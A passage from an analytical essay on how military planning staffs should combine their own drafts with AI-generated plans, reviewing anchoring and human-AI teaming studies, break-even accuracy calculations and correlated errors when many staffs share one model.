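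Shopping opinions have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's judgment got worse. It does suggest that a draft's influence can sensibly be called a bias when it is stronger than the draft's accuracy on that kind of question warrants, or when it depends on something irrelevant. By this standard, a staff that stays close to a good draft for good reasons is not biased, though one that departs from it to prove its independence may be.

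### What people and AI achieve together

Collins thinks people usually anchor too little on good advice. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people chose to use a forecasting model and could then change its forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by up to ten points did about as well as the model, but those who could change ten of the forecasts did worse.

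Broader evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, reports that the combination typically fell short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and beat both when people were stronger. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination usually did worse on decisions and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. The meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the problem was fading.

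Newer results make that unlikely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70 per cent of unassisted ones. The combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a larger shortfall than the 0.23 in the 2024 analysis.

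The second figure is less certain than the first. It comes from only 171 results, because few experiments test the AI alone. Choosing the better of two measured scores also tends to pick one raised by luck, as with the best tool in DASH-3, so the true shortfall may be smaller. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

A planning staff would most like to apply the creation result to its own work. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), another meta-analysis, supports that result, reporting small but consistent gains when people and generative AI work together on creative tasks. Writing a course of action is a creation task, since the planners start with a blank map and many plans could work. But a plan fails more like a decision does, because one flaw can make it useless. A crossing plan won't work if its bridge can't carry a tank,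 however inventive the rest is, whereas an essay with one weak paragraph may still be good.

Planning is probably best treated as both a creative task and a decision task. Sketching different ways across the river resembles the creative tasks in which people and AI have done well together. Choosing between two sites, or judging whether the fuel will last, is a decision, and in decisions like these the staff's changes to a better model's answer may well make it worse. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but they warn that this finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. In planning, the model might calculate the timetable while the officers argue about the reserve.

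None of these averages shows which draft should come first, because a staff combines its judgment with the model's whether it revises the model's plan or writes its own plan and revises that after seeing the model's. Finding out which order works better requires comparing staffs that work in each order.

### Judging before or after the advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments that varied whether people made their own judgment before or after seeing an AI's. In the first, 150 Spanish adults, nearly all without legal experience, read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. One group gave its rating before seeing a fictitious AI's assessment and the other gave it afterwards. The AI was right in two cases and wrong in the third, and nobody told the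 participants how accurate it was. Both groups also had to confirm or change the AI's assessment while it was on the screen.

| Share of people who were correct | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgment, AI right (correct in both cases) | 35% | 63% |
| Answer with the wrong assessment on the screen | 43% | 34% |

The first two rows show the trade-off that Collins described. People who saw the AI's assessment first did worse when it was wrong and better, by about as much, when it was right. The last row counts against the idea that a staff-first rule would protect officers. People who had judged well on their own lost most of their advantage once they saw the wrong assessment, and the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance.

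In the second experiment, 260 Spanish-speaking participants rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses in those three pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18, against 28 for people who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The advantage again disappeared once the judge-first group saw the assessment, with 31 per cent of that group and 30 per cent of the other correct in all three cases.

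This time, seeing a correct assessment first made no significant difference. Agudo and colleagues infer that correct advice is less useful than it seems. But they had removed the ambiguous statements to make the verdicts obvious, and advice can add little when the answer is obvious. Advice has much more room to help when a staff is planning a river crossing with contradictory intelligence.

Other experiments support judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe one in which people estimated whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing an algorithm's, and less accurate when they saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all.

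Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with something similar that had less. In one version they decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, and in others they had to ask for it or wait. The forcing functions reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had decided first did better than people who had seen it first, though even they sometimes followed it. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and people tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them perform better. A chief of staff should therefore expect complaints about a forcing step even if it works, and shouldn't judge the step by those complaints.

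Experts may have the opposite problem. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's advice made less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Senior planners may be more like these radiologists than like people hired online. If so, writing their own plan first could make it harder for them to give it up when the model's plan is better.

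Staff-first planning therefore seems to produce a judgment that the model has not influenced, then ask the same officers to revise it with the model's answer in front of them. Agudo and colleagues' experiments show that the first judgment can be valuable when the model is wrong, but in those experiments the value disappeared at the revision stage. If the staff writes first, it should keep a copy of its original plan and give any important disagreement to someone else to settle, as Agudo and colleagues also recommend. Whether that is worth the extra hours depends on how often the staff is right when the model is wrong.

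### Experts under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues studied people whose expertise was much closer to that of a planning staff. Their 28 participants worked in pathology, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

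With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI's estimate was nearer the truth than the expert's in 297 comparisons and further away in 234, so by this measure the experts should have given it slightly more weight than their own. They gave it slightly less, about 0.44 overall (0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it).

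Rosbach and colleagues describe this shift as stronger anchoring bias, but it may have been sensible. The experts' unaided estimates got worse when they had to hurry, so they were right to give the AI more weight. It is unclear whether they gave it too much.

The experts also appeared to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was better than their own and 0.30 when it was worse. Ideally the second weight would have been close to zero, although the experts could not know in advance which estimates were worse. Both figures may overstate the AI's influence, because the assisted round always came second. An expert who ignored the AI would still tend to land near its estimate when it was right, because she was looking at the same image again. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much of the change came from the second look.

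In some genetic tests it matters whether tumour cells make up more than 25 per cent of a sample. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts started on the opposite side of that threshold from the AI and moved to its side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and made a new one in 38. So although the AI reduced the average error, the switches it prompted across the threshold did slightly more harm than good. Similarly, a staff's estimates of march times could improve on average, but a few bad changes could still keep the bridge from arriving before daylight.

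There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 points to 28 with the countdown. This fits the idea that hurried people follow bad advice further. With so few cases, it is only weak evidence, and a ten-second timer is a poor way to simulate a night without sleep.

### Making people question a written plan

Unlike pathologists checking a single number, a staff has to check a long text in which each step depends on others. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came closer to this when they tested forcing functions on AI-written plans for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising council minutes. The 214 participants, from Britain and the United States, each reviewed five plans and the drafts that followed from them. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant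 steps.

Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

When the plans contained errors, the group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest and the group that imagined a failed step accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked the button. When the plans were sound, the group that just clicked the button rejected the most, though these differences could also be due to chance.

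Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduces over-reliance most effectively, but their further analysis makes this doubtful. In the raw results, the people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate verdicts. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the same group was the least accurate, and its odds of a correct verdict were less than half those of the people who only clicked. The researchers don't resolve this conflict. The safest reading is that one question can work better than another, but neither has yet proved better than no question.

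Participants who were asked about a failed step found the question more helpful, although their group accepted the most errors. This matters for the river crossing because "what if this step fails?" is a natural question for a staff to ask, and officers may feel they have examined a plan once they have answered it. Before adopting such a question, a headquarters should try it in its own test with planted faults.

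Ghosh and colleagues showed every participant the AI's plan before the forcing question appeared, so they tested a way of checking a draft but not the effect of planning first. It seems plausible that people who had sketched their own plan would have noticed a missing step more easily, because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to question.

The model can also help without giving planners an answer to anchor on. Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, while others saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The second group judged more accurately and repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes, though they also missed slightly more of the answers it got right. For the river crossing, the planners could ask the model for the evidence for and against each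 possible site, then choose a site themselves before asking for a complete draft.

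## Calculating when a separate staff draft improves the result

A separate staff draft can improve the result only if it is sometimes sound when the model's draft is not, and someone can tell which draft to use. A headquarters can quantify both conditions. The calculation is easiest for a question with two possible answers, such as whether to cross at the northern or southern site, and most of the evidence concerns such questions.

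### Independent answers compared with advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using an AI's judgment. In the usual arrangement, one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final choice. The alternative is a form of independent combination in which a second person breaks the tie when the first disagrees with the AI.

The researchers used ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on subjects that included skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and criminal re-arrest. They took answers that people had given without AI and calculated what each possible pair of people would have decided, so nobody served as a tiebreaker in practice.

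Combination was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though the lead ranged from 0.2 points to 6.6. It came from the third of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed:

| Share of disagreements that ended in the right answer | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who saw the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreaker who had not seen it | 71% | 47% |

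People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. Tiebreakers, who simply answered the question, agreed with the AI twice as often when it was right. They also agreed with it much more often when it was wrong, and across all the cases where the AI was wrong, combination was about 12 points less accurate than advice. Combination was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

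On the table's rounded averages, combination beat advice but did no better than the AI alone. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, so always siding with it would have settled about 62 per cent of them correctly. The tiebreakers also got about 62 per cent right, while the people who saw the advice got about 52 per cent.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also found that combining human and machine judgments was less accurate than using the machine alone. This held in all six of its datasets, one of which compared a language model's geopolitical forecasts with those of 500 people. In all six, the combination was 2 to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. A commander who will never let a machine settle a question should therefore prefer combination to a panel of officers,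 but one who is willing to follow a good model may lose accuracy by combining.

### Whether answering first entrenches a weaker answer

These results bear on staff-first planning only where people gave their own answers before they saw the advice. In three of the ten datasets (re-arrest, faked videos and one of the two on skin cancer images), people answered, saw the advice and could revise immediately, as a staff-first rule requires. In three others (the second skin cancer dataset and both colonoscopy datasets), doctors had answered in an earlier phase or session. In the remaining four (news headlines and beer, book and hotel reviews), different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer how many had changed their minds.

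The 34 per cent figure averages all ten datasets, so it is not the rate for people who had just committed to an answer. But Berger and colleagues report the same tendency in every dataset, including the three that resemble staff-first work. In those three, combination beat advice by 5.8 points on re-arrest, 4.6 on faked videos and 4.7 on skin cancer. The skin cancer result could be chance, since it rests on 20 dermatologists and 24 images. So a staff that writes first can hold on to a weaker answer after a better one arrives.

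It is harder to show that committing first causes this. Combination's lead was smaller (1.1 to 3.3 points) in the three medical datasets where the doctors' first answers were older, as expected if recent commitments are harder to give up. But the largest lead came from the hotel reviews, where the people who saw the advice had not answered beforehand.

The re-arrest experiment allows a more direct comparison because another group saw the AI's prediction straight away. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that people who answered before seeing the prediction came closer to following the AI as often as they should. However, they were no better at judging which predictions to follow, and perhaps slightly worse.

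### Trusting the right drafts

Discrimination is the ability to tell which of the model's answers to follow, and it is separate from overall trust in the model. Suppose a staff and a model disagree on 40 questions, and an ideal judge who saw both answers would side with the model on 30. A staff that sides with the model on only 15 trusts it too little. If the staff sides with the model on 30, but many of those are questions where the judge would not, it has the right amount of trust but poor discrimination.

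Guo and colleagues measured the two kinds of loss in an experiment with questions from an American law-school admission test. People followed the AI too often, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more sceptical would not have helped much. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal judge would have gained almost nothing from seeing their answers.

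Berger and colleagues use a standard measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(share of correct advice adopted) − z(share of wrong advice adopted)

Both shares refer to cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who adopts correct and wrong advice equally often scores zero, however much they trust the AI. Someone who adopts 84 per cent of correct advice and 16 per cent of wrong advice scores about 2. The averages in the table, 34 and 20 per cent, give a score of about 0.4.

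A chief of staff can change officers' overall trust by telling them the model's tested accuracy. Telling the model's good plans from its bad ones probably takes more specific knowledge, such as knowing that the model tends to ignore cloud when it chooses infrared weapons.

### The break-even accuracy

Let h be the share of questions that an officer answers correctly alone, and m the share that the model does. Combination gives the right answer if the officer and the model are both right, or if only one of them is right and the tiebreaker agrees with that one. Berger and colleagues add up these chances, assuming that the tiebreaker is as accurate as the first officer and that nobody's errors are related:

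accuracy of combination = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh = 2hm + h²(1 − 2m)

They do not state the model accuracy at which combination stops being worthwhile, but it follows from the formula. Combination overrules the model only when both officers disagree with it. This corrects a mistake if the model is wrong and both officers are right, which happens with probability (1 − m)h². It creates one if the model is right and both officers are wrong, which happens with probability m(1 − h)². Combination therefore beats following the model only if

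(1 − m)h² > m(1 − h)², or m ÷ (1 − m) < [h ÷ (1 − h)]²

The left side of the second version is the model's odds of being right, and the right side is the square of an officer's odds. The break-even accuracy is the model accuracy at which the two sides are equal.

| Accuracy of each officer | Break-even accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
| 48% | 46% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

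An officer who is right 70 per cent of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Squaring those odds gives 5.44, which are the odds of a model that is right 84.5 per cent of the time. Two fairly good officers who work independently can therefore improve on a model that is clearly better than either of them.

Suppose the model is right 85 per cent of the time, just above that break-even. In 1,000 choices between two sites, the officers would correct about 74 of its mistakes and overrule about 77 of its right answers. Combination would then be right 84.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the model alone, so the officers' time would be wasted. If the model were right 80 per cent of the time, combination would raise accuracy to 82.6 per cent.

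Staff-first revision does much worse in the same example. If officers who are right 70 per cent of the time adopt 34 per cent of the correct advice that contradicts them and 20 per cent of the wrong advice, their final answers are right about 77 per cent of the time. That is better than working alone, but 8 points below following the model. To match the model without accepting more wrong advice, they would have to adopt about 67 per cent of that correct advice.

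A better tiebreaker raises the break-even, because the break-even odds are now the product of the two officers' odds, not the square of one officer's. If the first officer is right 70 per cent of the time and the tiebreaker 85 per cent, combination beats any model that is right less than about 93 per cent of the time. Similarly, Berger and colleagues found that people did better in combination than with advice when a strong or middling performer broke the tie, and worse when a weak one did. So a division should give this job to its best available judge, preferably a rested one.

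The DASH-3 figures give a much more lopsided result. If h is 0.48 and m is 0.97, combination would be right about 71 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for following the model. This is only an illustration, because the figures are shares of viable plans and do not measure accuracy on questions with two answers. A person who writes a viable plan from a blank map 48 per cent of the time may be quite skilled, although the same rate would be worse than chance when choosing between two sites.

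### A second plan is another option

Two different plans can both work. The staff's plan might cross the river at the northern site and the model's at the southern one, and either could get the division over before daylight. Disagreement is therefore much weaker evidence that something is wrong with the model's plan than it would be on a yes-or-no question, where only one answer can be right. A rule that discards a plan because two officers would have written another one makes little sense.

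The second draft gives the commander another option. With the DASH-3 figures, both drafts fail 1.6 per cent of the time (0.03 × 0.52) if the staff and the model fail independently. At least one draft is then viable 98.4 per cent of the time, which is 1.4 percentage points better than the model alone.

But the staff gets that benefit only if it chooses well. Both drafts are viable 46.6 per cent of the time, so either choice is safe. Exactly one is viable 51.9 per cent of the time, and it is nearly always the model's. To match a policy of simply taking the model's draft, the staff must pick the viable one in about 97 per cent of those cases:

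0.466 + 0.519 × 0.972 = 0.97

If the staff picks correctly 90 per cent of the time, its final plan is viable about 93 per cent of the time, and the extra work would have made the result worse.

The case for a second draft is much stronger when the staff's plans are closer in quality to the model's. Suppose the model's drafts are viable 85 per cent of the time and the staff's 70 per cent. At least one draft is then viable 95.5 per cent of the time. When only one is viable, the staff needs to pick it only 71 per cent of the time to match the model alone. If the staff picks it 85 per cent of the time, the final plan is viable 90 per cent of the time, a gain of 5 points over the model alone. At 60 per cent, there is a loss of 4 points. On a yes-or-no question with the same accuracies, combining the two answers gained nothing.

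In general, the staff's odds of picking the right draft must be at least the model's odds of success divided by the staff's own. A second draft can add at most the share of problems on which only the staff succeeds, which is 1.4 per cent with the DASH-3 figures and 10.5 per cent here. A headquarters can calculate this limit from its test results before spending time on second drafts.

No experiment has measured how well officers choose between their own plan and a model's. The people in the ten datasets who saw the AI's advice settled about half the disagreements correctly, which would not be nearly good enough. Plans may be easier to judge in one respect, because many faults show up in a calculation. A planner can work out that a bridge won't carry a tank without an opinion about who plans better in general. But officers are not neutral judges of a plan they have just written, which is another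 reason to let someone else choose.

These calculations also count any viable plan as a complete success, which understates what a second draft can offer. Suppose both plans would work, and their quality scores have the same average and vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. A commander who could always recognise the better plan would gain 5.6 points on average over picking one at random. The gain shrinks if the model's plans are usually better or if the commander can't tell which plan is stronger.

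A headquarters can also add options without writing a full second plan. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses how well a person chooses from an algorithm's shortlist. If the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and rank the options independently, a shortlist of two is more likely to lead to the best option than either ranking alone. If the algorithm's order influences the person's ranking, the result is worse than following the algorithm.

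In a made-up example, a model ranks three possible crossing sites, putting the best one first 60 per cent of the time and second 25 per cent. An officer who can recognise the best site in a pair three times out of four will choose it 64 per cent of the time from the model's top two (0.85 × 0.75). But if she favours the site listed first, she might recognise the best site 85 per cent of the time when it comes first and only 30 per cent when it comes second. Her success rate would then fall to 58.5 per cent, and she would do better to take the model's first choice, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The officer should therefore rank the sites before she sees the model's list, and a clerk should remove the order from the list before giving it to her. Ranking three sites first takes the staff only minutes.

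### When the staff and the model fail together

All these calculations assume that the staff is as likely to succeed on the problems where the model fails as on any others, which is often too optimistic. A misleading intelligence report can spoil both drafts, and so can a mistake in a machine-made mission analysis like the one at Fort Polk.

If the model again succeeds on 85 per cent of problems and the staff on 70, but the staff also fails on two thirds of the problems where the model fails, then only the staff succeeds on 5 per cent of problems, down from 10.5, and only the model succeeds on 20 per cent. At least one draft is viable 90 per cent of the time, down from 95.5. When only one draft is viable, the staff has to pick it 80 per cent of the time to match the result of using the model alone. If the staff failed every time the model did, its draft could add nothing. The overlap could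 also be smaller than chance would produce. If the model fails mostly where its data is out of date, and the officers know the ground, they might succeed on 90 per cent of the problems where it fails, which would raise the maximum gain to 13.5 points.

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of combining answers to yes-or-no questions. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, two officers are each right 70 per cent of the time, and all their errors are independent, combining their answers raises accuracy 2.6 percentage points above the model's. That gain disappears if each officer is right only 50 per cent of the time when the model is wrong and 75 per cent of the time when it is right.

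Two officers can also make the same errors. Berger and colleagues model this by letting the second person sometimes copy the first. If the tiebreaker in effect copies the first officer half the time, the break-even accuracy for officers who are right 70 per cent of the time falls from 84.5 per cent to about 75, because the second opinion adds less new information. In five of their six datasets, people's answers were more closely related to one another's than to the machine's. Officers who trained at the same staff college and have worked in the same cell for a year may well give similar answers too, so a tiebreaker from another headquarters would probably be more useful than one from the same cell.

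A model can write a second draft in only a minute, but a draft from the same model or a similar one may repeat the first draft's mistakes. A headquarters should therefore not assume that two model drafts are independent.

### What the extra hours could have bought

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how much longer people take when they answer before seeing an AI's advice. Members of the public prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of rules. The best medicine scored one point and a workable but inferior one scored half a point. In the first experiment, with a timer running, people who answered first took 56 seconds per puzzle and averaged 0.75 points. People who saw the advice immediately took 39 seconds and averaged 0.72.

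Answering before seeing the AI's advice made people less likely to agree with it when it was wrong or second-best. They gave the same answer as the AI in 42 per cent of these cases, against 56 per cent for those who did not answer first. In a second experiment, with 316 people, those who answered first under time pressure also agreed with such advice less often, but there was no reliable difference in accuracy.

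At the first experiment's rates, people who saw the advice at once would score about 5.5 points in a five-minute shift, and people who answered first would score about 4. A plans cell has one plan to deliver by six o'clock, so it doesn't gain by finishing more tasks. The value of the time saved by skipping a separate draft depends on how much officers can improve the plan by using that time to check it.

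In the river crossing example, suppose again that the model's drafts are viable 85 per cent of the time. If the staff spends all four hours checking and repairs 60 per cent of the bad drafts without spoiling any good ones, the final plan is viable 94 per cent of the time. If it spends three hours writing its own plan instead, it can choose between two drafts. The chosen plan is viable 90 per cent of the time if the staff's drafts are viable 70 per cent of the time, their errors are independent of the model's, and the staff has an 85 per cent chance of picking correctly when only one draft is viable. If the staff can repair a quarter of the remaining bad plans in the last hour, the figure rises to about 92.6 per cent.

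Model-first does slightly better in this example, but modest changes in the assumptions would erase or reverse its lead. If four hours of checking repaired only 40 per cent of bad drafts, the separate staff plan would win by 92.6 per cent to 91. The two would tie if writing a plan taught the officers enough about the problem to repair about 40 per cent of the remaining bad plans in the last hour. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it for military planners.

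A division can measure these repair rates by extending its planted-fault test. One group of officers would spend four hours working on a faulty draft. A second group would spend three hours planning the same operation themselves, then one hour on the draft. The division would count how many plans each group made viable. It should also try a third group that first spends only forty minutes sketching the crossing site, the main effort and the reserve. That group would still have more than three hours to check the draft, and its sketch might be enough to reveal a crossing site that the model had missed.

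## Errors shared by every staff that uses the same model

A staff can use the break-even accuracy to judge whether a second opinion improves on the model's answer, but the measure doesn't account for ten staffs relying on the same model. Suppose the model tends to put river crossings where the approach roads are best. On most rivers that is sensible, and each staff that follows it gets a better plan than it would have written. In a wet spring, though, the low ground where those roads run floods. The senior commander can send troops over a neighbour's bridge if one crossing fails, but not if all ten staffs chose low ground and lost their crossings together.

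Ten sound plans can also interfere with each other, as when a navigation app sends every driver down the same side street. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result about decisions such as hiring. A group that shares one algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone and nothing unexpected happens. The closest military case is probably competition for something scarce, such as a bridging company that every plan needs first. The higher headquarters that allocates the bridges should notice that conflict in advance, but it is less likely to notice that all ten plans contain the same mistake about a type of riverbank.

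How many staffs share a model depends largely on what their department buys. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with only a military version of Google's Gemini, and now also offers ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). By late September 2026, more than two million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Much of their work is routine paperwork, so we don't know how many staffs plan with the same model. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) warned that there is often only one "best" model for a task, which gives a military "a predictable single point of failure".

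### Ten staffs and ten crossings

In DASH-3, 3 per cent of the best tool's plans and 52 per cent of the humans' plans were not viable. Suppose these rates apply to ten staffs, each planning one crossing. If all ten follow one model, and it fails either for all of them or for none, the expected number of failures is 0.3 and all ten crossings fail 3 per cent of the time. If each staff plans alone and their failures are unrelated, the expected number is 5.2, but all ten fail only 0.14 per cent of the time (0.52¹⁰). The last column shows the same calculation for staffs that fail only 10 per cent of the time.

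| | One shared model, 3% failure | Separate staffs, 52% failure | Separate staffs, 10% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.3 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Four or more fail | 3% | 86% | 1.3% |
| Eight or more fail | 3% | 7% | less than one in a million |
| All ten fail | 3% | 0.14% | one in ten billion |

With the weaker staffs, separate planning makes a total loss about twenty times less likely, but it makes losing eight crossings out of ten, which would also be a disaster, more than twice as likely. Diversity can therefore make even severe losses more common when it requires much weaker plans. In this example, it makes a disaster less likely only if the commander could survive losing eight crossings.

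The answer is different for staffs that fail 10 per cent of the time. They still have more than three times as many failures as the model on average, but they are much less likely to have many at once. If damage is proportional to the number of failed crossings except when all ten fail, separate planning is better only when losing all ten is more than about 33 times as bad as losing one. For the staffs that fail 52 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 180 times.

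Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting only one crop, which a single disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which deals mainly with hiring, argues that a quick analogy with agriculture shouldn't convince anyone. The ten crossings support that caution. A farmer whose mixed crops fail half the time may be better off with a single crop that rarely fails.

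The example also treats the model harshly by assuming that it always fails everywhere at once. Ten rivers differ, and so do the reports that ten staffs feed into the model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a formula that allows for partly shared failures:

overall failure rate = π + (1 − π)a

chance that all n fail = π + (1 − π)aⁿ

Here π is the chance of something that defeats every staff, such as a faulty update from the vendor, and a is each staff's chance of failing otherwise. If the model's overall failure rate is still 3 per cent but π is only 1 per cent, then a is about 2 per cent. All ten crossings now fail together 1 per cent of the time. Four or more also fail about 1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with separate staffs that each fail 10 per cent of the time. A force therefore needs to know what share of the model's failures have a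 common cause, and the public accounts of DASH don't give that figure.

### How different the models' mistakes are

Giving the staffs different models helps only if those models fail on different problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

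When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed, so a headquarters that buys the two best models may get similar mistakes from both. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

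Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such figures mean. If a question is hard, or one wrong answer is tempting, even unrelated people and models will make the same mistake. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for this, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement was slightly lower than expected. But their correction can also hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the method attributed the models' shared mistakes to hard questions. The similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models. They could not determine whether the questions or real similarity explained the agreement on the first leaderboard.

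The troops at the ten rivers suffer the same losses under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is right. If the problem is hard for everyone, officers planning without the model will probably fail too.

Sometimes the models agree because they are right. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, studied 37 models' answers to a test of over 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of those cases, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. An officer whose plan conflicts with every model's answer should therefore recheck the plan before dismissing the models. Unanimity isn't proof, though, because all 37 models missed 160 questions, and Bradley found that the official answer was usually right.

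Majority voting among models does not remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. A majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3 per cent correctly, fewer than four of the individual models did. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

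The vote did beat the average model, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. If fifteen models of that quality had made unrelated mistakes, their majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy by some 14 percentage points. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes a similar problem with 17 models that answer questions about pictures. Five of them came from one family, and when they made the same mistake, they could outvote the best model even if it was right.

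Multiple-choice tests probably understate the danger of shared errors in planning. Chen gave dozens of models the same 79 science questions in two forms. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same ten questions, or 13 per cent. This may be partly because, among dozens of models, one will often guess correctly from a short list of options. A model drafting a course of action has no such list. The result is provisional, since Chen's paper is a single-author preprint from a company and a panel of language models graded the written answers.

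In a separate test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). An estimate based on how often pairs failed together had predicted about 2 per cent. A division that compares its models only in pairs could therefore badly underestimate how often they will all fail together.

### Whether plans become more alike

A force's plans can also lose variety even if none of them is wrong. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found that AI makes people's ideas slightly more alike. The effect was stronger when the task limited which ideas were acceptable. Planning a crossing with three usable sites is probably closer to those tasks than to open-ended brainstorming.

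Within a single team, AI can seem to have the opposite effect. War on the Rocks says that language models are most obviously valuable to a planning team during divergent thinking, when the team generates possibilities. Both findings can be true, because a model might suggest five sites to a team that had thought of two, then suggest the same five to nine other teams.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied this effect across groups of people in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. Participants wrote scientific hypotheses and very short stories, either alone or with AI help at different stages. As more people used the same model, average quality rose and variety generally fell. Variety fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer.

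Quality was higher when people wrote the draft and the AI finished it than the other way round, but this order saved people little time. When the AI only suggested ideas and people did the writing, their hypotheses were more varied than those written without AI, and their stories were slightly less varied. A staff might therefore keep much of its variety by asking the model for possible crossing sites and then writing the plan itself.

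Nguyen and colleagues calculate a group's variety as the average difference between two pieces picked at random:

variety = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

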